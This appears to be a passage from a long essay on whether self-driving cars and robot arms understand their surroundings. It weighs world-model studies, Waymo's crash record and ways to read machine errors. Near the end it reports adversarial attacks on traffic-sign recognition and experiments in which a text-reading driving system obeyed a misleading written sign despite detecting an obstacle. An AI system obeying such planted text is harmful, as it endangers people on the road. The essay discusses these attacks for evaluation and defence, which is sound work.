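A video generator's picture of the world is easier to check than most models' because people can watch its predictions. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, trained generators on simple animations of moving and colliding shapes. The generators reproduced familiar kinds of motion almost perfectly. In one test, the training videos showed balls that moved either slowly or fast. When a new video began with a ball moving at a medium speed, the ball tended to drift toward one of the familiar speeds, although a ball with no force on it should keep its speed. Larger models and more data reduced errors on familiar motion but not on unfamiliar motion.

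In another test, all the balls in training were red and all the squares were blue. When the generator was given a blue ball, it turned the ball into a blue square. It had apparently matched the new object to the closest training example by color. A robot arm may similarly use the groceries on a table to match the table to a task.

In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 real events, such as falling dominoes and spreading liquids. They gave commercial video generators the beginning of each event and compared the generated continuations with the real footage. A score of 100% meant that the generated video matched the real one as closely as two recordings of the same event matched each other. The best model scored 29.5%, and OpenAI's Sora, whose videos looked the most realistic, scored 10%. Magi-1, a generator released in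 2025, soon reached 56% when it was given several seconds of the event first, so this weakness was shrinking quickly.

Work from 2026 suggests that the problem hasn't gone away. Zeng and colleagues write that even high-quality generated videos often violate common sense in their details. Zhang and colleagues found that the future images produced by Cosmos-Policy stayed accurate in poor light and even removed noise from the picture of the moving arm. But the scenes became badly distorted with certain unusual backgrounds, and the researchers expect such errors to lead to wrong movements.

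Abstract prediction has done better on some of these tests. In *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (2025), Garrido and colleagues, who include LeCun, measured V-JEPA's prediction error on pairs of videos, one of which showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. The error was usually larger for the impossible video, while models that predict pixels did little better than chance. This is a form of object permanence, which the software in the Cruise crash lacked. But Meta's researchers then made a harder version of the test, *IntPhys 2* (2025), with more complicated scenes. Most models, including V-JEPA 2, scored close to chance, while people got almost everything right.

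### Looking for a model inside the policy

A robot could also have a world model that nobody deliberately built. *General Agents Need World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its surroundings, and that others can recover those predictions from its behavior. The guarantee is weaker for agents that fail more often, so it gives little reason to think that a robot arm has such a model if it keeps returning to the place where a bottle used to be.

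Researchers can examine such a policy with a probe, a small program that tries to read a fact, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, from the network's internal activity. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States and Integration into a Cognitive Architecture* (2025), Lu and colleagues probed OpenVLA on LIBERO tasks. Their probes identified relations between objects with more than 90% accuracy in most layers. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025), by Molinari and colleagues, reports that the network's activity also contains information about how the scene is about to change.

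This is some evidence that VLAs have a model of the world, but OpenVLA's success rate fell to zero when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects. LIBERO scenes repeat so closely that a probe could score well by recognizing which task is under way, without the network keeping track of each object. Similarly, in Vafa and colleagues' Manhattan study, a probe could usually identify which corner the taxi network had reached, although the network's map was incoherent.

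More recent probing studies compare models trained in different ways. Yu and colleagues tried to reconstruct a later camera image from a policy's internal activity as it processed the current one. The reconstruction was more accurate for the version trained to predict the future, which also succeeded more often on LIBERO-Plus. Tang and colleagues similarly found that success correlated with how easily a probe could read the correct movement from the network. Both findings are correlations, and neither study shows that the policy uses the information the probe finds.

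To show that, researchers have to change the activity and watch what the robot does, as *Seeing Is Not Reaching* did with π0.5. That model failed at least partly because it didn't act on what it had already registered about an object's new position. A more accurate world model would not fix that unless the policy also learned to use it.

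## The view that the failures are unfinished engineering

Many engineers would regard π0.5's trouble with moved objects as an ordinary training defect, and their obvious next step would be to train it on scenes where objects move. People who hold this view think nearly every failure of self-driving cars and robot arms comes from a gap in the data, sensors, maps or rules. They expect failures to become rarer as developers fill the gaps, even if nobody ever agrees on what understanding is.

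### Faults that engineers can find

This view fits the failures whose causes investigators have traced. In the Uber and Cruise crashes and Waymo's first school bus cases, engineers identified specific faults in the software, rules or map. Uber's repair worked when the company replayed the Tempe crash.

Robot arms show a similar pattern. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT additional training, it improved mainly at handling the kinds of change that the new data included. Engineers take this as evidence that the right data fixes the problem, but Marcus or Mitchell could argue from the same result that each fix covers only its own kind of case. To choose between these readings, we need to know how well machines do in places and situations that no engineer prepared them for.

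Waymo argues from results. The company says its cars have hundreds of human lifetimes of driving experience, counting simulation, so the fleet regularly encounters pedestrians appearing from behind parked cars. It reasons that if the cars couldn't handle many of the difficult situations that people handle, their crash rates would not be so much lower than human drivers'.

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded Physical Intelligence, makes a similar argument about robots. In his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, he says that robots need large amounts of data from real robots, and warns against relying on substitutes such as simulation and videos of people. He expects robots to collect much of this data themselves once they are useful enough for people to put them to work.

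### How performance grows with data

If failures come from gaps in the data, they should decrease in a regular way as data grows. Researchers call such a regularity a scaling law. It usually takes the form of a power law, in which the error $E$ depends on the amount of data or computing $N$ as

$$E = aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to their results.

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo found a law of this kind in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). They trained networks of different sizes on up to 500,000 hours of driving to predict how the car and other road users would move. The networks' error in predicting recorded driving fell as a power law of the computing used in training. Larger training runs also produced better driving in simulation.

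For robot arms, the variety of the data seems to matter more than the amount. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and tested the resulting policies in new rooms and with new objects. Success rose roughly as a power law with the number of different rooms and objects in the training data. Beyond a certain point, more demonstrations in the same room added very little. In one afternoon, four people collected enough varied data to train policies for two tasks that succeeded about 90% of the time in new places.

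Physical Intelligence tested this on a larger scale in *π0.5* (2025). The company ran all its experiments in environments the model had not seen in training, using mock homes for the measurements and three real homes for the final test. There the robot did jobs such as putting dishes in the sink. The team varied the number of homes in the training data and found that, with about 100 homes, the model did roughly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. Recordings from other kinds of robots helped a good deal, and web data helped with unfamiliar objects.

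Yet in LIBERO, after further training on scenes that barely varied, π0.5 usually reached for the place where an object used to be. The same design can use its skills in an unfamiliar kitchen or return to a memorized spot, depending largely on its training data. This is probably the best evidence that the missing-bottle failure comes from training data and isn't built into this type of machine.

The new homes were a fairly easy test in one respect, though, because the tasks were ordinary household jobs and the homes were new mainly in layout and contents. On RoboLab's deliberately unfamiliar tasks, π0.5 succeeded only 28% of the time. Its successors have improved. One of them, π∗0.6, which also learned from its own practice, folded laundry in real homes and roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks.

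Under a power law, each further tenfold reduction in failures also requires many times more data. Suppose a robot fails in 10% of attempts after training in 100 homes, and $b$ is one half. Reducing failures to 1% would then take 10,000 homes, and reducing them to 0.1% would take a million. Steady improvement of this kind is good enough for a robot that occasionally drops a sock. For a car, however, the last fraction of a percent matters most, and average error is a poor measure of it because a situation that makes up one mile in ten million barely affects the average.

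### How Waymo's human benchmark is built

The largest body of evidence for the engineering view is Waymo's crash record. A week after California had barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that they had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The figure covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026 with no human driver. Waymo publishes the rates for each area:

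| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Over the full distance, these rates amount to about 180 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,020 for the human benchmark. Waymo's count includes crashes that were other people's fault and injuries to people outside the Waymo.

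Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of total mileage in the counties where the cars operate, keeping only passenger vehicles on surface streets. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes because, when two human drivers collide, the mileage total includes both cars. Nationally, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a single company's cars with the lower rate would make them look much worse than they are.

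Robotaxi companies must report every injury, but people don't report every crash to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The researchers also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

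The second adjustment probably matters more. Waymo's crash rate is similar in all five areas, but the human benchmark in San Francisco is more than three times the one in Phoenix. San Francisco therefore accounts for over half of the crashes that human drivers would have had, though only 30% of Waymo's miles. If San Francisco's benchmark were half as high, the overall reduction would still be about 76%. The exact percentage depends on the method, but only a very large error would remove Waymo's advantage.

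The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it includes all human drivers because it wants to know how its cars change the current level of safety. That is a reasonable question for a city to ask, but the answer doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. Nobody has good figures on how many miles such drivers travel.

### What outside researchers found

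The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the crash reports that companies had filed with the federal government and removed duplicates and events that weren't crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

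The results varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". It also criticized the federal reporting system, which doesn't require companies to disclose their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but its competitors don't, so IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates.

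A comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, summarized in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reduction was still 90% against recent models with modern driver assistance, so little of the difference seems to come from comparing new cars with old ones.

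Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path both made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. Human-driven vehicles hit the vehicle in front as often as they are hit from behind.

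Jang also found that simple comparisons of severity are flawed because about half of the driverless cars in the crashes had nobody inside to hurt. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag are also 82% less common. Empty cars therefore can't explain most of the lower crash rate.

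These patterns suggest that the cars do well because they monitor all directions constantly and can't be drunk or distracted by a phone, so they seldom run into a pole or the car ahead. Constant monitoring prevents many crashes and requires little of the knowledge that Mitchell and Marcus think machines lack. The crash record is strong evidence of competence, but it counts against the critics mainly where they predicted that machines without common sense would be too dangerous for wide use.

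### Whether the cars are getting better

The engineering view also predicts that failures will become rarer as the software improves. Waymo's published totals make this trend hard to see because they combine all its driverless miles, across old and new software. The company says that splitting the data by software release would leave too little for reliable statistics. Bryan Reimer of MIT, who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that the software and the cars keep changing, so many of the recorded miles may come from versions no longer in use.

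Waymo's cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than expected for human drivers after 127 million miles, and 95% fewer after 271 million. But they have had only about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected, so one more or less would shift the 95% figure noticeably. The reduction in all injury crashes was 82% in Waymo's totals through both March and June 2026. IIHS, using a different method, found an 81% reduction for the years to 2024.

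Waymo could still be improving even if its advantage stays level, because it has moved into new cities and can do little about drivers who run into the back of its cars. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of its injury crashes. Still, the claim that failures are becoming less common requires counts of particular failures over time. The public has such counts for only a few failures, including the recurring trouble in closed freeway lanes.

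### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Deaths are too rare for the same treatment. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. Americans were then dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet has that same rate $\lambda$, the probability that it covers $N$ miles without a death is $e^{-\lambda N}$. To be 95% confident that its rate is no higher, we need this probability to be at most 5%:

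$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} = \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that reaching that point would take perhaps 20 years without a death. By February 2026 the fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, and at that rate it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

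Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is almost at the threshold, but the calculation assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but if the count includes every crash regardless of fault, as Waymo's injury figures do, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor match for city streets. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to judge fatalities separately.

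Reimer's point about changing software applies even more strongly here. Waymo would have to leave one version unchanged for more than a year to demonstrate its safety by this method. Its engineers would never stop fixing faults for that long, and nobody would want them to.

### A blind spot that the average hides

Suppose there is a situation that a car meets once in 10 million miles and gets wrong every time. In 270 million miles it comes up

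$$\frac{270 \text{ million}}{10 \text{ million}} = 27 \text{ times}.$$

If every one of these failures also injured somebody, that would add 27 injury crashes to Waymo's 180 or so and lower its advantage over human drivers from 82% to about 80%. The cars could be completely unable to handle the situation and still have an excellent safety record.

Most of the failures that have worried regulators don't appear in the crash record. A car that passes a school bus without touching anyone hasn't crashed, and neither has one that drives through a closed lane and out again. The comparison also excludes the freeway incidents because it covers only surface streets. California's ban is therefore compatible with the 82% figure, because the state was objecting to a particular danger on roads that the figure doesn't cover.

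The same arithmetic limits how many harmful blind spots there can be. If each situation comes up once in 10 million miles and always ends in an injury, six of them would account for about 160 of Waymo's injury crashes, so there can't be many more than six. This is evidence against the idea that the cars constantly meet situations they can't handle, but it is much weaker for rarer events. If each situation comes up once in a billion miles, there could be more than 600 of them without exceeding Waymo's total. Marcus's argument concerns events of roughly this rarity, and a few hundred million miles are too few to settle it.

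### Maps and service areas

Waymo also chooses where its cars drive. Analysts pointed out to Quartz (2026) that the cars travel only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo notes that its main service areas get little or no snow, so neither its record nor the human benchmark includes much driving in snow. During floods, it has kept cars away from the roads most at risk.

Some of the understanding therefore comes from people, who work out where a lane leads, which streets the car can manage and when the weather is too dangerous, and give the car the answers. An engineer can fairly reply that human drivers also depend on signs, lane markings and weather warnings from other people. But a driver who finds a wall where the map shows a road stops trusting the map, while Cruise's car relied on a misplaced lane edge and kept driving.

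Developers can make cars less dependent on such preparation. Waymo's move into new cities suggests that it can repeat the preparation quickly, but doesn't show that its cars could do without it. Testing whether the car itself can cope with unfamiliar places would mean sending it down unmapped roads. Physical Intelligence ran a similar test on a small scale by putting a robot in a stranger's home.

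### The people who answer the cars' questions

Robotaxi companies also employ people whom a car can ask for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that about half of them work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A US team deals with collisions and the police.

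Waymo says these workers don't drive. The staffing figures support this, since 70 people can't steer a fleet that covers some 24,000 miles every hour. Waymo has a tool that would let them move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

However, the staffing figures don't show how often the workers help. Waymo says a typical exchange lasts only seconds. If each took ten seconds, 70 people could answer about 25,000 questions an hour, or roughly one for every mile the fleet drives. The true number is probably far lower, but the staffing figures alone don't rule out frequent help.

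Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars request help from remote workers, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo wrote only that requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a worker answers. If both statements are right, they support the engineering view, but outsiders can't check either. Reimer told Sataua that the cars are "highly automated" but have many "human components behind the scenes".

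The kind of help a vehicle needs from remote staff matters as much as how often it needs help. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) describes how the driverless truck company Aurora uses its remote staff. As an example of a situation that would benefit from human judgment, he gives an unusual road closure, which is the kind of event Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to handle. He compares the staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers, but a human driver seldom needs a dispatcher to explain what a row of cones means.

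Remote workers also make mistakes. In the Austin school bus case that the NTSB is investigating, one of them gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about the bus's signals. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but this one accepted it. Markey's office cites the case as a reason to doubt such assurances from the industry. A car can use its own sensors to check a suggested path for obstacles. It is much less able to check an answer about what something is, because it requests that answer when its own classification is uncertain.

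Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. He is surely right for passengers and regulators, and the crash record measures that combination. But it can't show how much of the result is due to the car. The San Francisco power cut, when some cars stood in traffic waiting for answers, gave only limited evidence of how they manage with less help than usual. Waymo could supply better evidence by publishing how often its cars ask for help in each kind of situation, and what they do when nobody replies.

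## What a mistake can and cannot show about understanding

Since a car can have a good crash record without much understanding of the road, critics rely more on mistakes as evidence. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that Marcus and Davis have carefully collected language models' errors as signs that the models lack understanding. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) likewise call unpredictable errors and poor generalization key indicators that AI systems don't understand the data they process.

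People make strange mistakes about things they understand well, so a failure alone does not show a lack of understanding. That conclusion also requires that a driver or robot with the relevant understanding would probably not have failed in the same way, which is true of only some errors.

### Knowledge and the chance to show it

Psychologists have the same problem with infants. Infants apparently know that things fall. When they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something. A baby may drop a favorite toy and seem not to expect it to fall, but babies drop toys because they can't control their hands very well.

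Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, call what a creature knows its "competence" and what it does its "performance". An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by a slip of the tongue still knows the past tense of "swim". In Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension", "competence" instead means doing a task well, whether or not knowledge is involved.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the Johns Hopkins University psychologist Firestone applies Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to image-recognition networks. Firestone wants researchers to check whether a network failed because it lacked knowledge or because something more superficial stopped it from showing what it knew.

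Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". This mistake is less absurd than it looks, because the network has to choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "none of these". When Firestone and a colleague gave people the same pictures and a similarly restricted choice, people tended to pick the network's label more often than chance.

Firestone also describes networks that label a picture of a cat "elephant" when the cat has the skin texture of an elephant. Another team trained networks on pictures in which texture didn't predict the correct label, and these networks learned to classify by shape. Firestone concludes that the original networks didn't use shape because nothing in their training had required it. The retraining result is good evidence about what such networks can learn, but weaker evidence about what the original ones knew, since the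 infants needed no retraining to show that they expected things to fall.

A fair comparison can also confirm that a difference is real. Researchers once wondered whether chimpanzees fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so they raised one with sign language. He learned some words but never the grammar. For machines, Firestone gives the example of judging whether two shapes are the same, a task on which nine networks did little better than chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. The pictures were simple, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, so no superficial obstacle seems to explain the result. Those networks are now old, but this way of comparing people and machines still works.

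### Judging machines by an idealized driver

People usually judge a machine's mistake against what a person would have done, and they tend to imagine a person at their best. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) calls this bias "anthropofabulation" in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, and he takes the idea from research on animals. In some studies, children sat on a familiar adult's lap during the test, while chimpanzees faced strangers from behind a plastic screen. Researchers then attributed the difference in scores to intelligence.

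Comparing self-driving cars to "an attentive person" carries the same risk, because real drivers aren't always attentive. Drivers who know deep water is dangerous still misjudge floods, and five other vehicles passed the same school bus that a Waymo car passed in Austin.

People can miss a change to something they have just chosen. Buckner describes experiments in which people pick one of several options, and the experimenter distracts them and then hands them a different one. Most readily explain why they chose the option they were handed, often without noticing the switch. They could still tell the two options apart if they saw both, so someone who misses something in plain view can still know what it is.

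Buckner thinks people also underestimate how much experience humans learn from. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and the brain may replay the experience during sleep, so he suggests counting those ten minutes as tens of thousands of training examples instead of one. By that standard, the teenager in LeCun's example who learns to drive in 20 hours has had far more training than it seems.

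These comparisons remove some bad reasons for denying that machines understand, but they don't show that machines do. Buckner explicitly leaves open whether networks can learn to tell causes from correlations, which is much of what Mitchell and Marcus doubt. *Anthropocentric bias* (2024), which builds on his work, accepts that people too easily see human abilities in language models, but warns against correcting this with the opposite prejudice. It quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober's advice that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

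When a person makes a mistake, their other behavior also usually shows that they have the knowledge the mistake suggested they lacked. A driver whose engine dies in a flooded underpass will probably climb out and wave at the cars behind to stop. To judge a machine's mistake fairly, we also need to know what the machine does in similar situations.

### How much one error should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh an error. Let $K$ be the hypothesis that a machine has some particular piece of knowledge, $L$ the hypothesis that it lacks it, and $E$ the error. Then

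$$\frac{P(L \mid E)}{P(K \mid E)} \;=\; \frac{P(L)}{P(K)} \times \frac{P(E \mid L)}{P(E \mid K)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds, before the error, that the machine lacks the knowledge. The second, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the error if the machine lacks the knowledge divided by its probability if the machine has it. Multiplying the two gives the odds after the error.

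All the numbers in the next two examples are invented. In the first, someone moves a bottle to the other side of a well-lit table, and a robot arm reaches for the old place. Suppose a policy that can't use the word "bottle" to find the bottle would do this 90% of the time, and a policy that can would do it 3% of the time, through some slip. If the odds were even beforehand, they are now

$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{0.90}{0.03} = 30 \text{ to } 1,$$

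so the probability that the policy lacks this ability has risen from 50% to about 97%.

In the second example, mud covers a car's sensors and the car hits a box lying in the road. Suppose a car that doesn't know boxes are solid would hit it 96% of the time, and a car that does know would hit it 94% of the time, because neither can detect it. The odds become

$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{0.96}{0.94} \approx 1.02 \text{ to } 1,$$

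or about 50.5%. The crash may be much worse than the failed grasp, but it reveals almost nothing about what the car knows.

The rule also explains why critics and engineers can see the same error and still disagree. A critic who starts at 10 to 1 that the arm lacks the ability ends at 300 to 1. An engineer who starts at 10 to 1 that it has the ability ends at only 3 to 1 that it lacks it. The error shifts both sets of odds by a factor of 30, whereas the muddy crash gives neither person much reason to change their odds.

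Repeating a test under the same conditions adds less evidence than it seems to. Suppose a policy that has the ability fails only in the 3% of laboratories where the camera is badly aligned. In such a laboratory the arm will fail every time, so ten failures there are hardly stronger evidence than one. A failure in another laboratory, with a different camera and bottle, would multiply the odds by 30 again, to 900 to 1.

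A success, too, is evidence of an ability only to the extent that a policy with the ability is more likely to succeed than one without it. An arm would pick up a bottle from its usual place whether or not its policy could find a moved one, so that success leaves the odds almost unchanged. With the invented numbers, a policy that can find a moved bottle has a 97% chance of reaching it and one that can't has a 10% chance, so reaching it multiplies the odds in favor of the ability by nearly 10.

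*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a similar argument by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. They consider a network's ability to recognize objects as accurately as people do to be weak evidence that it works like people. They call for severe tests, which a network would probably fail if it worked differently.

Mitchell and Krakauer describe a language model, BERT, that came close to human scores on a test of understanding arguments. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped give away the right answers. When they removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing. Mitchell warns in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that a test that works well for people may measure the same ability badly in machines, because machines can memorize answers or find shortcuts that the test's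 designers never considered.

Nobody has real values for these probabilities, and the hardest one to estimate is $P(E \mid K)$, the chance that a machine with the relevant knowledge would still make the error. Someone with an idealized human in mind will set it too low, so every error will look like strong evidence that the machine lacks the knowledge. The superficial obstacles that Firestone describes all raise this probability. Much of the disagreement about what a failure proves is therefore about how often a driver or robot that knew better would have failed anyway.

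### Understanding in degrees and in kinds

The calculation treats knowledge as something a machine either has or lacks. This is reasonable for a narrow ability, such as finding a named bottle, but less so for understanding as a whole. Dennett thinks comprehension is built up from competences that don't themselves involve comprehension. A person can understand things even though none of their brain cells do. If understanding always required a part that already understood, that part's understanding would need the same kind of explanation, and so on without end. So at some point, parts that understand nothing must combine into something that understands a little.

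On this view, we should ask how much a self-driving car understands, and about what, rather than whether it understands the road. Waymo's cars, for example, could recognize a school bus without understanding why they had to wait for it, and Cruise's could recognize a pedestrian without allowing for the possibility that one was under the car.

Dennett believed that understanding comes in degrees, but in *The Singularity* (2015) he wrote that people always tend to credit machines with too much of it. He worried about "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". For someone with that worry, an error is useful mainly because it shows where a machine's competence ends. A regulator deciding whether to allow self-driving cars on freeways needs to know those limits, but doesn't have to settle whether the cars understand what they are doing.

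Mitchell and Krakauer doubt that all understanding belongs on one scale. They cite a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, who split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. They describe human understanding as relying on compact models of causes that need little data, while large networks use correlations on a scale no person could manage. They ask whether this might be "a new, nonhuman form of understanding" instead of competence without comprehension, and they expect the two forms to suit different problems.

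Millions of recorded miles show how cars behave at a busy intersection, so a self-driving car's network has plenty of correlations to learn from. But very few recordings show highway patrol cars deliberately holding back traffic. A human driver handles this by guessing what the officers want.

People often take an error that no person would make as a sign that a machine understands less. But the machine may have a different kind of understanding, and may avoid errors that people make every day. If understanding means using knowledge to act suitably in new situations, though, a nonhuman kind must also work in new situations. A robot arm that closes its gripper on air when reaching for salad dressing isn't showing a different kind of understanding.

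### Altered signs and misleading images

Some of the strangest errors come from adversarial examples, which are images or objects that someone has altered to make a network misclassify them. To a person, the result may look unchanged, or like a stop sign with some marks on it, but the network classifies it as something else. Many people take this as proof that the network never had the concept of a stop sign.

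Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict what the photograph shows. A network uses these patterns because its training rewards any cue that works. A small alteration to the photograph can change them without changing anything a person relies on.

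To test this, the researchers trained networks on images in which only the unnoticed patterns matched the labels. To a person, the labels looked wrong. The networks still classified 63.3% of normal images correctly on one standard ten-category collection, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% on another collection. Networks with ordinary training scored 95.3% and 96.6%.

Buckner concludes from this work that a network's classification of an altered image may not be a mistake. Networks may detect real patterns that are too subtle for people to notice, and he suggests that such patterns may help programs predict how proteins fold. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), he argues that researchers need a theory of artifacts to determine which of these patterns they can trust.

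Li, Wang and colleagues think the patterns are less valuable than they seem. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), they tested the patterns with three other training methods, which learn from images without labels. The features people can see remained useful, but the patterns people don't notice became hardly usable. They conclude that these patterns are closer to shortcuts that happen to suit one way of training. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes a middle position, arguing that many of the patterns are entangled with meaningful features and look like noise only when we see them on their own.

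For road signs, Buckner's conclusion is hard to accept. A protein folds the same way whatever features people use to study it, but a stop sign means stop because people agreed on a shape, a color and a word. It still means stop when a shadow falls across it. A network that relies on other patterns is using a shortcut, even though it may be accurate on ordinary days.

Some evidence suggests that more of the right knowledge helps. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes networks that learned to match signs with written descriptions as well as labels. For one network, accuracy on signs with misleading shadows rose by 12.5 percentage points, from about 61% to 74%. When the researchers used irrelevant text instead, accuracy fell by 6.4 points, so the content of the descriptions mattered. The improved network still got about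 a quarter of the shadowed signs wrong, and other networks gained less.

Commercial cars have resisted altered signs much better than laboratory networks have. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of four commercial car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of attack and system. Their average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced them.

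One likely reason is that many cars store a sign in memory once they have detected it, so a later misreading doesn't remove it. Engineers have given these cars a simple version, for road signs, of the persistence that Uber's software lacked for pedestrians. The result shows that an error in one part of a system doesn't necessarily cause a driving error, but we can't infer much from it about whether the cars know what a sign is for.

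Newer systems that can read have a different weakness, which is that they may obey misleading text. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) describes experiments at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in simulation and with a miniature car. In one, the car followed a written instruction to go ahead even though its own output included a warning that it might hit something. People also obey false signs, but few would after noticing an obstacle in the way.

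The driving-technology company Mobileye told Ismail that such a sign would be a concern only for a car that relied on a single model of this type for everything. Its own system compares several models and sensors. More generally, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) says the resistance of vision-language driving systems to physical attacks "remains unclear". The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that repeated patterns can make camera-based systems misjudge distances. Such an error is closer to an optical illusion than to a missing concept.

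### When a failure is telling

An error is strong evidence of missing knowledge when a machine that had the knowledge would rarely have made it. Four conditions help to establish this, each by ruling out an innocent explanation:

1. The machine sensed the relevant facts, so the cause wasn't a blocked or weak sensor.
2. A suitable action was available to it.
3. It succeeded in a matched control, meaning the same task without the feature that caused the trouble, so it wasn't simply broken or bad at the task.
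4. The error recurs when irrelevant details change, so it wasn't a fluke.

An error that doesn't meet these conditions is no evidence that the machine understands. It just doesn't settle much.

Uber's crash in Tempe clearly meets the first two conditions, since the sensors detected Elaine Herzberg early enough for gentle braking to stop the car. The other two are harder to judge, because investigators reconstructed a single event. Volvo varied Herzberg's walk in simulations, but it was testing its own braking system, and Uber replayed the crash with repaired software.

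The investigators, however, knew the software's design, which was better evidence than repeated trials. The software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed, so the same problem would have occurred with any pedestrian whose label kept changing. The crash therefore reveals a definite gap, since the software had no way to represent one person persisting through several labels. Engineers had left this out and later added it, so "unfinished engineering" and "missing knowledge" both correctly describe the fault.

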